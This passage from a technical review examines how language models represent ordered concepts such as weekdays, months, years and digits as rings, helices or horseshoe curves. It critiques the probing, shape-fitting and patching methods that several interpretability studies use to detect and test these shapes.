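The product $We_k$ is the $k$th column of $W$, so the days land exactly on a circle in calendar order. If we swap the second and fifth columns, Tuesday and Friday change places on the circle. If we replace the matrix with the single row $(1, 2, \dots, 7)$, the days land on a line. SMDS would find each of these maps with a stress near zero. Testing on new prompts wouldn't reveal the problem, because a new sentence about Tuesday lands near Tuesday's corner, which $W$ maps to the right place.

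### Telling a ring from a simplex

The most direct check is to leave out a whole value, for example by fitting the map on six days and seeing where it puts Thursday. If the activations form a ring, any three days are enough to fix a linear map of the plane (with a shift), and Thursday lands between Wednesday and Friday. If each day has its own direction, the other six days contain no information about Thursday's. Least squares then puts Thursday at the average of the other six, which is close to the centre of the circle, slightly towards the side opposite Thursday's correct position.

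For a concept with many values, ordinary test prompts partly provide this check, because they include values that weren't used in the fit. In the calendar task, this is true of about 30% of the dates in each test fold. If each of the 365 dates had its own direction, those unseen dates would land near the centre, and the circle's stress would be about 0.19 even without noise. The stress measured on the real activations is lower, so 365 separate directions can't explain the ring of dates. Twelve separate directions, one for each month, could still explain it, because every month appears in training.

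Another check is how much of the variance the shape accounts for. If the centroids form a ring, one plane captures all of their variance, whereas any plane through the centroids of a seven-cornered simplex captures only a third, because they vary equally in six dimensions. PCA can find the ring's plane without labels, but it also produces curves from any set of points whose similarity decreases smoothly with distance.

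### What random labels can rule out

Studies of probes usually use random labels to guard against overfitting. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the word vectors of ELMo, an early language model. They built a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can do well on the control only by memorising each word's label. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, while a small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. They call the difference between the two scores selectivity. The network's high accuracy on the real task is much weaker evidence about ELMo, because the network could learn almost any labelling.

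Tiblias and colleagues cite this work for their control, in which they shuffle the labels among the prompts. The surface of durations and dates passed it easily, scoring 2.2 to 2.6 against about 0.5 with shuffled labels. On the eight main tasks, the shuffled scores were between 0.2 and 1.0. Points scattered at random around a circle, regardless of their labels, would already score 0.97 for the circle, so zero isn't the right baseline for these scores. The circle of clock times therefore scores only just above chance.

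Shuffling labels among prompts breaks the link between a date and its label, so 3 March might count as June in one prompt and as October in another. The control shows that SMDS doesn't fit shapes to noise, but it can't distinguish a simplex from a ring. One-hot weekdays, which form a simplex, would fit the circle perfectly with true labels and badly with shuffled ones, just as a ring would.

A better control for this purpose relabels whole values, which is closer to what Hewitt and Liang did. For example, Tuesday is relabeled as Friday in every prompt. A linear probe can fit the scrambled circle as well as the calendar one if the weekdays are represented as one-hot vectors, but not if they lie on a flat ring, because no linear map can reorder the ring.

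*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses both kinds of control on probes that separate successful from failed activations. Success rates differ between positions in the text, so a probe could do well by detecting only the position. One control gives every activation at a position the same random label, to measure what the probe detects beyond position. The other shuffles the real labels within each position, to test whether the probe can separate activations at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers passed the shuffling test.

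*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best model for a control task is a pure memoriser, so the task looks nothing like natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the probes used representations from a random model instead of a trained one. Control accuracy therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe, so it doesn't measure the probe's capacity alone. This dependence is useful for studying shape, because if a circle with the days in scrambled order fits as well as one in calendar order, the activations keep the days apart without ordering them.

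### Four questions about 23 × 17

Even a real ring may come from a concept other than the one being tested. If the twelve months lie on a circle, averaging the months in each season gives four points that form a square in seasonal order. A circle would then fit the seasons well under SMDS, even if the model represented only months.

Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, test for this with arithmetic, where we can name every intermediate quantity in advance. Their running example is 23 × 17 = 391. In the method taught at school, we multiply the units digits, 3 × 7 = 21, then write down 1 and carry 2. A probe that finds the last digit of the answer, 1, might actually be detecting the intermediate product, 21.

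They ran GPT-J 6B, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B on all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99, and on the 3,023 multiplications whose answer is a single token in all three models. For each model, they kept the problems it solved and collected activations at the final equals sign in five layers. The 108 concepts include digits, carries, sums and partial products. They ran each analysis three times: on the raw activations, after removing the direction of the answer token, and after rescaling every activation to length one. A "cell" is one combination of model, task, layer, concept and preprocessing, and each kind of preprocessing has 1,620 cells.

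Every cell goes through four stages:

1. **Decodability.** Group the problems by value, such as the last digit of the answer, and compute a centroid for each group. Keep the directions along which the centroids vary more than they do in 99% of 1,000 random shuffles of the labels. The concept is decodable if at least one direction survives.
2. **Shape.** Write the activation's coordinates along these directions as $z = W^\top\phi(y) + \varepsilon$, where $\phi(y)$ lists the coordinates of value $y$ on a candidate shape and $\varepsilon$ is noise. For a circle of digits, $\phi(y)$ is $(\cos\frac{2\pi y}{10}, \sin\frac{2\pi y}{10})$. Then compute the shape's marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the data averaged over all possible $W$. The best shape has to beat a cubic curve by 5 nats, or a factor of $e^5 \approx 150$. With six or fewer values, the threshold is 10 nats.
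3. **Ownership.** Take a list of related concepts, drawn up before the experiments, and remove all their directions from the activations. Fit the shapes again. If the shape's lead over the cubic curve grows, the concept owns the shape. Otherwise the concept inherits it.
4. **Causal use.** Replace the part of the activation that lies in the shape's directions with its average, and measure how the score of the correct answer changes. The shape counts as causally active if the change differs by at least half a logit (the unit of these scores) from the change for random directions.

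| Stage | All concepts | Last digit of a product |
|---|---|---|
| Decodability | 1,445 of 1,620 cells (89%) | Decodable in all three models |
| Shape | A ribbon or torus in all 338 strongly supported comparisons | Ribbon in GPT-J and Llama, torus in Pythia |
| Ownership | 253 of 1,330 owned (19%), 1,077 inherited (81%) | Inherited in all 30 cells |
| Causal use | 41% of owned and 42% of inherited shapes | Above the threshold on average in GPT-J and Pythia |
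| All four | 46 of 1,330 cells | None |

The 89% decodability figure covers only the raw activations, and it understates how easy this stage is to pass, because 155 of the 175 cells that failed had too few problems to test and only 20 failed the test. Depending on the model and task, 78% to 91% of concept pairs also have directions that are more closely aligned than random subspaces would be. Finding a decodable concept in these models is therefore very weak evidence of which quantity the model represents.

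Only 46 of the 1,330 shapes pass all the criteria. About 32% earn the top evidence grade, 19% are owned and 42% are causally active. If these properties were unrelated, about 33 shapes would pass, so 46 is slightly more than expected.

### Why the ribbon keeps winning

The shape stage has an important advantage over SMDS, which can discard whatever doesn't fit the shape. Kumar and colleagues map the shape onto the activations and score it on every direction they kept, so a circle scores lower if the activations also vary outside its plane. If the weekdays were represented as one-hot vectors, a circle would account for only a third of the variance.

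The two winning shapes, a torus and a ribbon, are also the most flexible on the list, since their fitted formulas have the most coordinates. The torus combines two circles of different periods, and the ribbon is a helix whose radius grows or shrinks with the value. Apart from a constant, the ribbon has five coordinates and the torus four, compared with three each for the cubic baseline and the simple helix, and two for the circle.

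Suppose the ten digits sit at the corners of a regular simplex. Their centroids vary equally in nine dimensions, so any independent coordinate explains one ninth of the variance. The ribbon would explain five ninths, the torus four ninths and the cubic curve three ninths. The ribbon would explain the most variance even though the digits don't form a ribbon.

Marginal likelihood penalises flexible shapes, but with thousands of problems the gain from a better fit outweighs the penalty, because the gain grows in proportion to the number of problems and the penalty grows only with its logarithm. Among the basic quantities of the written method, the median lead over the cubic curve in strongly supported comparisons is 10,866 nats, compared with a threshold of 5.

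Kumar and colleagues also compare their top-graded shapes with 10,000 permutations of the values. This control would detect a simplex if each permutation relabels whole values, so that every 3 becomes, say, an 8, but not if it shuffles the labels problem by problem. The safest reading of the 338 comparisons is that circles and simple helices leave out real structure, but the comparisons don't establish that a ribbon captures all of it.

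### Shapes that a concept has to inherit

Some of the inherited verdicts follow from the definitions. The last digit of a product depends only on the product of the two units digits. It is 1 when that partial product is 1, 21 or 81, so the centroid for the digit 1 is a weighted average of three other centroids:

$$\mu_{\text{digit }1} = w_1\,\mu_{1} + w_{21}\,\mu_{21} + w_{81}\,\mu_{81}$$

Each weight is a partial product's share of the problems. All ten digit centroids are weighted averages of this kind, so they lie in the space that the partial-product centroids span. When Kumar and colleagues remove that space, they also remove the digit's directions and its shape. This would happen however the model arranged its activations. They note that an inherited verdict is the expected outcome here.

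The same holds for many other concepts. Kumar and colleagues list related concepts for 46 of the 108, and 16 of those 46 are each a function of a single concept on their own list. Examples are the units digit of an operand, which depends only on the operand, and the carry in multiplication. The argument holds only approximately in practice, because the first stage drops rare values and weak directions, which can leave the removal incomplete. That probably explains why 33 of the 298 verdicts on operand digits were "owned", although the definitions imply that none should be.

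The rule for ownership is also strict. If a shape's lead over the cubic curve fell from 20,000 to 15,000 nats after the removal, the shape would count as "inherited", even though most of the evidence for it would remain. The 81% therefore includes both shapes that a concept shares with its relatives and shapes that come entirely from them.

Answer digits and carries own none of their 217 shapes, while operands, column sums and partial products own some of theirs. Kumar and colleagues conclude that ownership follows the direction of the arithmetic. But their tests follow the same direction. They test operands and their digits against each other, but they test every other concept only against the quantities from which the written method computes it. For example, they test the answer against the column sums, but not the reverse.

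This matters for the cell that Kumar and colleagues present as a success. In GPT-J at layer 20, the sum of the two tens digits in an addition (2 + 1 = 3 for 23 + 17) passes all four stages. Removing the directions of both tens digits removes 70% of the variance, yet the ribbon's lead over the cubic curve rises from 29,580 to 55,758 nats. They interpret this as a code for the column sum that the two digits don't account for.

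The 19 possible sums, from 0 to 18, wind around the ribbon about twice, so sums that differ by ten lie at similar angles. With the same carry, they also give the same tens digit in the answer. GPT-J is about to output that answer, and its tens digit isn't on the list of related concepts, so the ribbon could belong to the answer instead. Kumar and colleagues warn that omitting a related concept can lead to attributing a shape to the wrong one. Adding the answer's tens digit to the list would test whether the ribbon belongs to the answer.

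### How much of the effect lies in the shape's directions

Removing all the first-stage directions lowers accuracy by an average of 12.6 percentage points across the 1,330 cells. Removing only the directions that the selected shape occupies, at most five, lowers it by 7.7 points on average, or 61% as much. This share is 69% in GPT-J, 60% in Pythia and 42% in Llama.

The median cell has nine directions. If the effect were spread evenly across them, an arbitrary five would keep 56% of it, so 61% is unimpressive for a typical cell, though it is more impressive for cells with many more directions (the largest has 199). The random directions in the fourth stage don't test this, because Kumar and colleagues draw them from all 4,096 dimensions, where five random directions contain very little of the activation's variance. Random directions from within the probe's subspace would make a better comparison.

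The intervention also erases or replaces directions without moving an activation along the ribbon. It can show that the output depends on the five-dimensional space containing the curve, but it could have the same effect if the representations formed a simplex in that space.

### Helices and digit circles

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found numbers on a helix in the same three models used in the pipeline. They ran GPT-J on the integers from 0 to 360 and applied a Fourier transform to the activations after the first layer, much as Fu and colleagues later did with input embeddings. The strongest repeating patterns had periods of 2, 5 and 10. This method doesn't fit a map to the activations, and it can distinguish a simplex from a more orderly arrangement, because all periods would be equally strong if every number had its own perpendicular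 direction. The first principal component also rises roughly in a straight line from 0 to 99.

Their "generalised helix" combines these patterns in one formula for the activation of a number $a$:

$$h_a = C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]^\top$$

The periods $T_1$ to $T_4$ are 2, 5, 10 and 100, and the matrix $C$ places the curve in activation space. Kantamneni and Tegmark chose 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10. The nine terms could explain at most 9% of the variance in a simplex of 100 numbers, so a good fit is informative.

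They tested the fit by patching. They ran the model on a problem with a different number in place of $a$, replaced that number's activation with the helix's approximation for $a$, and measured how much the logit of the original answer rose. The table gives the rise at the best layer for three kinds of problem in GPT-J.

| Replacement | $a + b$ | $a \times 1.5$ | $x - a = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full activation | 8.34 | 7.86 | 6.70 |
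| Helix | 7.21 | 5.16 | 4.56 |
| Nine principal components | 6.13 | 6.65 | 4.77 |
| Polynomial | 3.09 | 4.84 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix preserves more of what the model uses than the first nine principal components do. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no such effect, though it should have worked equally well if the numbers formed a simplex. Numbers that Kantamneni and Tegmark left out of the fit also landed in the right places on the curve. The evidence for an ordered, periodic arrangement is therefore better for numbers than for most concepts. But the principal components did better than the helix on the other two problems in the table and on integer division, and Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that number representations may have structure that the helix misses.

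Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, propose that language models represent each digit of a number on its own circle. They started from the errors Llama 3 8B makes when adding several numbers. When the correct sum is 833, the model is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 834, as if it had misread one digit. When it adds four to eight numbers, about 80% of its wrong answers have only one wrong digit.

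They then trained circular probes on 1,800 of 2,000 numbers and tested them on the other 200. In Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, the probes recovered every digit for 91% and 92% of the test numbers, respectively. Probes for other bases rarely exceeded 20% accuracy, and a probe that used a single circle for all 2,000 values was right less than 1% of the time. A separate direction for every number can't explain the result, because the test numbers weren't in the training set, but ten separate directions for each digit position could, since all ten digits were.

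Levy and Geva also found circular probes more accurate than linear ones, but digits placed at the corners of a simplex would produce the same difference. Mapping the ten noisy corners onto a circle instead of a line puts neighbouring digits about two and a half times further apart relative to the noise.

These accounts are more similar than their names suggest. The only helix that Kumar and colleagues included had a single period, so they did not test the ribbon against the four-period curve of Kantamneni and Tegmark. A torus with periods 10 and 5 is made of two of that curve's circles. The two studies also examined different tokens, with the helix for $a$ coming from the number's own token and the ribbons from the equals sign.

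The representations of a single digit's ten values can form a circle, a simplex or something in between. Any arrangement of ten digits combines five periods: 10, 5, 10/3, 5/2 and 2. Period 10 alone gives a circle, while all five with equal variance in every dimension give a regular simplex. Kantamneni and Tegmark's curve uses periods 10, 5 and 2, and the longer periods are stronger, so its digits lie between a circle and a simplex. The share of variance at each period would describe this arrangement better than calling it either shape.

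An intervention by Levy and Geva roughly shows where the digits of Llama 3 8B lie on this scale. They reflected a number's activation through the centre of one digit's circle, which should add 5 to that digit modulo 10 and so turn 375 into 325. This would work every time if the digits formed a pure circle. If they formed a simplex, the circle would hold only two of the nine dimensions, so the reflected activation would still be closest to the original digit.

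The model gave exactly the intended number in 10–15% of cases, depending on the digit, and a close one in about half, such as one with the digit off by one. That is more often than we would expect if the digits formed a simplex, but less often than if they formed a pure circle. But Levy and Geva intervened at layer 3, and some information about the number may already have moved to other tokens by then, which would also lower the success rate.

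## Why would training on text produce circles and lines?

In English text, "January" appears near "February" and "December" more often than near "August". In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026), Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues argue that such patterns are enough to put the months on a circle. They start with word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector, learned only from which words appear near each other. Their account would also explain why different model families form similar shapes, since the models all train on much the same language.

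### From word counts to coordinates

Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that words $i$ and $j$ appear close together, and let $P_i$ and $P_j$ be how common each word is. Karkada and colleagues combine these numbers into a table with the entries

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\frac12(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)}$$

An entry is 0 if two words appear together exactly as often as chance predicts, and 1 if they do so three times as often. Karkada and others found in earlier work that training word2vec, a standard embedding method, roughly amounts to choosing vectors whose dot products match the table's entries. The best vectors come from the table's eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a list of numbers that is only scaled when multiplied by the table, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. Each eigenvector gives every word one coordinate, and words spread out more along coordinates with larger eigenvalues.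 SMDS computes the coordinates of its ideal shapes in the same way.

The main assumption is translation symmetry, meaning the entry for two months depends only on the interval $\delta$ between them, so $M_{ij} = C(\delta)$. January and March then have the same entry as June and August. Each row of the table is the row above it shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moving to the front. A matrix with this pattern is called circulant.

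### Twelve months on a ring

Suppose the similarity $C$ is 1 for a month with itself and halves with every month of separation. January then has 0.5 with February and December, 0.25 with March and November, and 1/64 with July. Now multiply the matrix by the list $v_j = \cos(30°j)$, a wave that completes one cycle over the year. The months $\delta$ before and $\delta$ after month $j$ have the same weight, and

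$$\cos(30°(j+\delta)) + \cos(30°(j-\delta)) = 2\cos(30°\delta)\,\cos(30°j)$$

Each such pair therefore contributes a multiple of $v_j$, and the multiple is the same for every month. The whole list comes back multiplied by

$$\lambda_1 = C(0) + 2\sum_{\delta=1}^{5} C(\delta)\cos(30°\delta) - C(6) = 1.98$$

so it is an eigenvector. The sine wave has the same eigenvalue. For waves with $k$ cycles per year, the angle becomes $30°k$ and the last term becomes $C(6)\cos(180°k)$.

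| Cycles per year | Eigenvalue | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (sine and cosine) | 1.98 | 44% |
| 2 (sine and cosine) | 0.98 | 22% |
| 3 (sine and cosine) | 0.61 | 13% |
| 4 (sine and cosine) | 0.42 | 9% |
| 5 (sine and cosine) | 0.36 | 8% |
| 6 (one wave) | 0.33 | 4% |

The remaining eigenvector gives every month the same coordinate, and PCA removes it by subtracting the average. The leading pair puts month $j$ at

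$$0.575\,(\cos 30°j,\ \sin 30°j)$$

which is a circle in calendar order. Any similarity that falls steadily with the interval gives this result, because the once-a-year pair then always leads. If months half a year apart were also very similar, the pair with two cycles could lead instead and put January on top of July.

The months form a perfectly flat ring only if the similarity between them is $C(\delta) = \cos(30°\delta)$. In the halving example, the months lie between a flat ring and a simplex, as the ten digits do. The leading plane captures 44% of their variance, compared with 100% for a flat ring and 18% for a simplex. For real months, Karkada and colleagues use an exponential formula that also counts the January before and the January after, and the leading plane then captures less than about 63% of the variance, however slowly the similarity decays. So the account predicts a ring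 with a good deal of structure outside its plane. The first part of that structure is the pair of components with two cycles per year, which bends the ring into a saddle.

### Cutting the ring open

Years don't wrap around, so if similarity again halves with each step, the first and last of twelve consecutive years have a similarity of only 1/2048. The pairing argument fails near the ends, where a year has neighbours on only one side. The eigenvectors are still waves, but the ends determine their frequencies. After centring, the leading eigenvector is a sine wave covering about three quarters of a cycle, with an eigenvalue of 2.21. The next is a cosine wave covering slightly more than one cycle, with an eigenvalue of 1.71. Plotting these two eigenvectors against each other gives an open, horseshoe-shaped curve.

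| From January, or year 1, to | Months: all dimensions | Months: leading plane | Years: all dimensions | Years: leading plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February, year 2 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| April, year 4 | 1.32 | 0.81 | 1.32 | 0.51 |
| July, year 7 | 1.40 | 1.15 | 1.40 | 1.11 |
| December, year 12 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 1.41 | 0.79 |

In the full space, the distance between two years levels off near 1.41 as they get further apart, because distant years have almost nothing in common. In the leading plane, this levelling-off appears as a bend in the line of years. There, year 1 is closer to year 12 than to year 7, although it has less in common with year 12. The plane also exaggerates how much distances differ. In the plane, July is almost four times as far from January as February is, but in the full space it is only 1.4 times as far.

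For a continuous line from −1 to 1 with similarity $e^{-|\Delta x|/\sigma}$, Karkada and colleagues derive every component. A wave with frequency $k_n$ has the amplitude

$$a_n = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2k_n^2}}$$

so slow waves are the largest and faster ones add ripples. Any two components plotted against each other trace a Lissajous curve, the figure drawn by two oscillations at right angles.

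These ripples suggest a simpler explanation for the winding curves that Olah attributes to the needs of later layers. Word embeddings have no later layers, yet their curves also wind through many dimensions, so extra bends are poor evidence that a model needs them.

### Tests on Wikipedia and Gemma

Karkada and colleagues counted word pairs in 3.37 million English Wikipedia articles, using a vocabulary of 25,000 words. For pairs of months and pairs of years, the entries in the resulting table depend mainly on the interval between the two and fall roughly exponentially as it grows. They fitted the rate of decay to these counts and used it to predict the curves. They then compared the predictions with word embeddings computed from the full table and with residual-stream activations from Gemma 2 2B for prompts such as "The month of the year is January".

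Both the ring of months and the open curve of years appeared in the embeddings and in Gemma. The comparison is largely visual, and Karkada and colleagues say they predict the components' frequencies and relative sizes but typically don't predict their overall size accurately. They found a similar match for the 48 contiguous US states, where the leading components vary slowly across the map, but they first had to drop Gemma's largest component, which separated two-token state names from the rest.

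The irregularities are more informative than the smooth curves. "May" is out of place in the word embeddings because it is also a verb, so Karkada and colleagues left it out when they computed the principal components. In Gemma, "May" was also out of place when the prompt was the bare word, but in a full sentence the distortion faded over successive layers. The curve of years in the word embeddings has kinks at the two world wars, which would not be expected in a generic curve. An unusually large number of Wikipedia articles discuss those wars.

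In another experiment, Karkada and colleagues removed the month–month statistics by setting those entries to the value expected by chance, then recomputed the embeddings in 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a ring in the correct order (again leaving out May). They attribute this to the many other words that are seasonal, such as "ski", which appears more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach", which does the opposite. A table of only the twelve months and ten seasonal words was enough to recover the order, but the number words "one" to "seventeen" were not.

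They also derive this robustness from a model in which each word has its own preferred time of year. The eigenvalues for the season grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, so changing the 144 entries for pairs of months hardly affects the leading eigenvectors once there are enough other seasonal words.

This is good evidence about word embeddings but weaker evidence about language models, because the experiment edited a table of counts instead of the text a language model trains on. The proofs also apply only to embeddings, and Karkada and colleagues leave open how to extend them to activations that change with context.

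### Distance along the curve

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, ask what the distances on such a curve mean. They describe a concept as a set of values with a distance $d$ between them, such as the number of days between two dates, counted the shorter way around the year. They scale the model's vectors to length one. They assume that the map from values to points is continuous, as in the definition of a feature manifold, and that the cosine similarity of the points for nearby values is a smooth, decreasing function $g$ of the squared distance $d^2$.

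The squared distance between two vectors of length one is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. For a small step this is about $-2g'(0)\,d^2$, so a step of size $d$ in the concept has length $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}\,d$ in the model. Adding up many small steps gives

$$L(\text{curve}) = \sqrt{-2g'(0)}\;L(\text{concept})$$

The shortest path along the curve between two dates is then proportional to the number of days between them, even if the curve winds so much that the straight-line distance isn't.

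To estimate path lengths, Modell and colleagues linked each point to its nearest neighbours and added up the links. For dates in one of OpenAI's text embedding models, these lengths correlated at 0.97 with the distance around the year. Colour names fitted the colour wheel less closely. Years of the 20th century in layer 7 of GPT-2 followed the curve in nearly perfect order, but the path lengths didn't match the number of years between them, because recent years were further apart.

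Modell and colleagues then replaced each year with $\log(2019 - \text{year})$, where 2019 is the year OpenAI released GPT-2, and the correlation was 0.99. On this scale, the decade from 1989 to 1999 is 4.6 times as long as the decade from 1900 to 1910. They chose the scale after the simpler one had failed on the same data, so it should be tested on another model, with that model's release year in place of 2019. Path lengths are also easy to get wrong, because one false link can create a shortcut across the curve. They report that such links often have to be removed by hand.

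Karkada and colleagues assume that only the interval between two years matters, which conflicts with the logarithmic scale. The conflict could come from different training text or from the SAE that Modell and colleagues used to isolate the years in GPT-2.

The two accounts also disagree about small steps. Under an exponential similarity, the squared distance grows in proportion to $d$, not $d^2$. In the twelve-month example, a step of two months has length 1.22, while two separate steps of one month add up to 2. Dividing the year more and more finely would make the path grow without limit, which the assumption about cosine similarity rules out. Keeping only the first few components removes the fast waves that cause this. Modell and colleagues usually had to project activations onto a few dimensions before path lengths made sense. They suspect this is because the other dimensions contain further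 kinds of meaning, but exponential decay would be another reason.

### Correlated features in a small space

Word embeddings come from counts, but a similar ring appears in networks that rely on superposition. Elhage and colleagues experimented mostly with features that occurred independently, so interference between them was noise that the network had to remove. They noticed that correlated features sometimes merged into one, which looked more like PCA than superposition, but had no theory to explain it. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* shows that interference between correlated features can be useful.

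In its main experiment, each sample $f$ records which of 10,000 words occur in a passage of 20 lines or paragraphs from Wikipedia. A network compresses this list to $m$ numbers and then reconstructs it as

$$\hat f = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W f + b)$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and column $w_i$ of $W$ is the direction for word $i$. Every other word $j$ in the passage adds $w_i \cdot w_j$ to the reconstruction of word $i$. If "December" and "Christmas" have similar directions, a passage containing "December" raises the estimate for "Christmas", which is often correct. A passage that lists all twelve months hardly raises it, because directions on opposite sides of the circle cancel out. With $m = 1{,}000$, the months formed a ring in order.

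This arrangement also keeps the weights small. If each of $d$ words needs a direction of length one, the squared weights add up to about $d$, whereas projecting onto the $m$ leading principal components brings the sum to only $m$. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, therefore favours the projection.

The ring depends on the network having too few dimensions to give each feature its own. In a smaller experiment with twelve features whose correlations form a cycle, the network arranged them in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions it arranged them in opposite pairs, and with twelve it made them all perpendicular. In the Wikipedia experiment, the months became nearly perpendicular at a size where Roman numerals were still arranged in order.

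If this were the whole explanation, rings for common concepts should fade in wider language models, unless the number of stored features grows as fast as the width. Tiblias and colleagues' scores for the circle of dates show no such fading between the smallest and largest Llama models, but these scores don't measure how much of the variance the ring accounts for.

The paper also describes circles that correlations can't explain. Networks trained on modular addition (arithmetic on a clock face) place numbers on circles even when each pair of numbers occurs only once in the data, because they need the sine and cosine of each number to compute the sum. In one such network, keeping only these sine and cosine directions lowered accuracy from 100% to 94%, while removing only them lowered it to 3%. The paper calls such features value-coding because a linear map can read a quantity from them. It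 calls detectors for single words presence-coding. A ring of months in a language model could come from the statistics of text, from a need to calculate with months, or from both.

### Horseshoes without language

Long before language models, statisticians found the same kind of open curve that years form in other ordered data. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, compared 401 members of the 2005 US House of Representatives by how often they disagreed in 669 votes. When they plotted the members using multidimensional scaling, each party formed a horseshoe.

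To explain them, Diaconis and colleagues assume that the members of a party stand at equal steps along a straight line from left to right. They convert each distance $d$ into a dissimilarity $1 - e^{-d}$, since only short distances are reliable. For a position $x$ between 0 and 1, the two leading components are approximately

$$\sin(3.67(x - \tfrac12)) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos(6.39(x - \tfrac12))$$

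which together trace a horseshoe. The equations that fix these frequencies are the same as those of Karkada and colleagues for years, with $\sigma = 2$. So the curve of years is the horseshoe effect, with words in place of politicians. The order along the horseshoe is real and broadly agrees with ratings by an advocacy group. But the bend isn't a fact about politics, because in the model the members stand on a straight line.

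Even largely random points produce this curve. Suppose the first vector is a random vector of length one in a space with thousands of dimensions, and each later vector is half of the previous one plus 0.87 times a new random vector of length one. The similarity then roughly halves with each step, so twelve such vectors give the same horseshoe as the twelve years. Each vector has a large random part of its own and only partly overlaps with its neighbours, so the points don't come from an underlying smooth curve.

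Researchers in other fields have misread such patterns. The blog post *Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped* describes oscillating curves in PCA plots of human genetic data and of a neural network's weights during training, and attributes them to PCA instead of the data. In neuroscience, Shinn called such waves "phantom oscillations". Dyer and Kording (2023) warn in their commentary on his work, *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, that patterns that feel simple and intuitive can mislead, because the method optimises only certain statistical properties of the data.

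An ordered curve in a PCA plot may therefore show only that the model represents neighbouring values similarly. A closed ring also shows that the last value resembles the first, but a noisy plot may not distinguish a ring from a horseshoe, whose ends also bend towards each other. In SMDS, a semicircle fits events of the 20th century best, but this too may reflect only the similarity of neighbouring values, because a linear map can extract something close to a semicircle from the two slow waves of a horseshoe.

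### Evidence beyond the curve

The simplest check is to compare the January and December centroids in the full space. If they are no more alike than those of January and July, the ring in the plot is an open, horseshoe-shaped curve whose ends look close only in the projection.

One can also compare the model's irregularities with those of its training text. For each pair of months, the irregularity is the pair's similarity minus the average similarity of all pairs with the same interval, calculated separately for the co-occurrence table and the activations. PCA alone would not explain agreement between the two sets of differences, so if they agree, the model's geometry follows the text in detail.

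Researchers could test what causes the ring of months directly by training small language models on edited text that keeps lists of months in calendar order but replaces month names everywhere else with random ones. The ring should weaken considerably if it comes mainly from seasonal words, but if it remains, the lists are enough to produce it.

The co-occurrence counts also predict how flat the ring should be, meaning how much of the variance among the months lies in the circle's plane. If the counts predicted half and a model's activations had 90% there, the extra flatness would need another explanation, such as training on questions that require counting forward by months.

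## Do models use these shapes to answer questions?

Even if a model's activations for the weekdays form a perfect ring, the model may not use it. Later layers could ignore the ring, read the day from it and work out the answer in some other way, or compute with the ring itself, for example by rotating Monday's point two sevenths of a circle to reach Wednesday. Researchers have to change the activations and see how the answers change, because measuring the shape more precisely can't show which of these happens.

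### Moving a weekday around its ring

Engels and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on prompts such as "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is" and similar prompts about months. Seven days and seven offsets give 49 weekday questions, and twelve months and twelve offsets give 144 month questions. An answer counts as correct if the model scores the right day or month higher than all the others.

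| Model | Weekdays | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

Guessing would get 7 and 12 right, so GPT-2 performs at chance. Its activations still contain ordered rings for both concepts, so a model can have a ring without being able to do the arithmetic. Mistral and Llama fail in a different way, when the same problem is written in plain numbers, as in "5 + 3 (mod 7)".

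The intervention, which Engels and colleagues ran on Mistral and Llama, changes the activation at the token for the day named in the question:

1. Collect the activations at one layer over all the prompts and keep their first five principal components, given by a matrix $W$.
2. Number the days and fit a linear map $P$ from the five components to the circle $c(\alpha) = (\cos\frac{2\pi\alpha}{7}, \sin\frac{2\pi\alpha}{7})$, where $\alpha$ is the day's number.
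3. Choose a different day $\alpha'$ and replace the activation with
$$x^* = \bar{x} + W^\top P^+\left(c(\alpha') - PW\bar{x}\right)$$
where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation and $P^+$ converts a position on the circle back into the five components. Everything outside the circle's plane now has its average value.
4. Run the remaining layers and compare the logits of the new and the original answer.

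If the prompt is "Two days from Monday is" and the patch replaces Monday's point with Thursday's, the model should rate Saturday as more likely than Wednesday. Engels and colleagues tried all six other days in each weekday prompt and all eleven other months in each month prompt, for a total of 294 weekday interventions and 1,584 month interventions.

In early layers, the circular patch had almost the same effect as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where attention copies the day to the last token of the prompt. The circular patch also usually did better than replacing all five principal components, but that comparison is uneven because the circular patch sets the rest of the activation to its average, while the five-component patch leaves the rest unchanged, including any traces of the original day.

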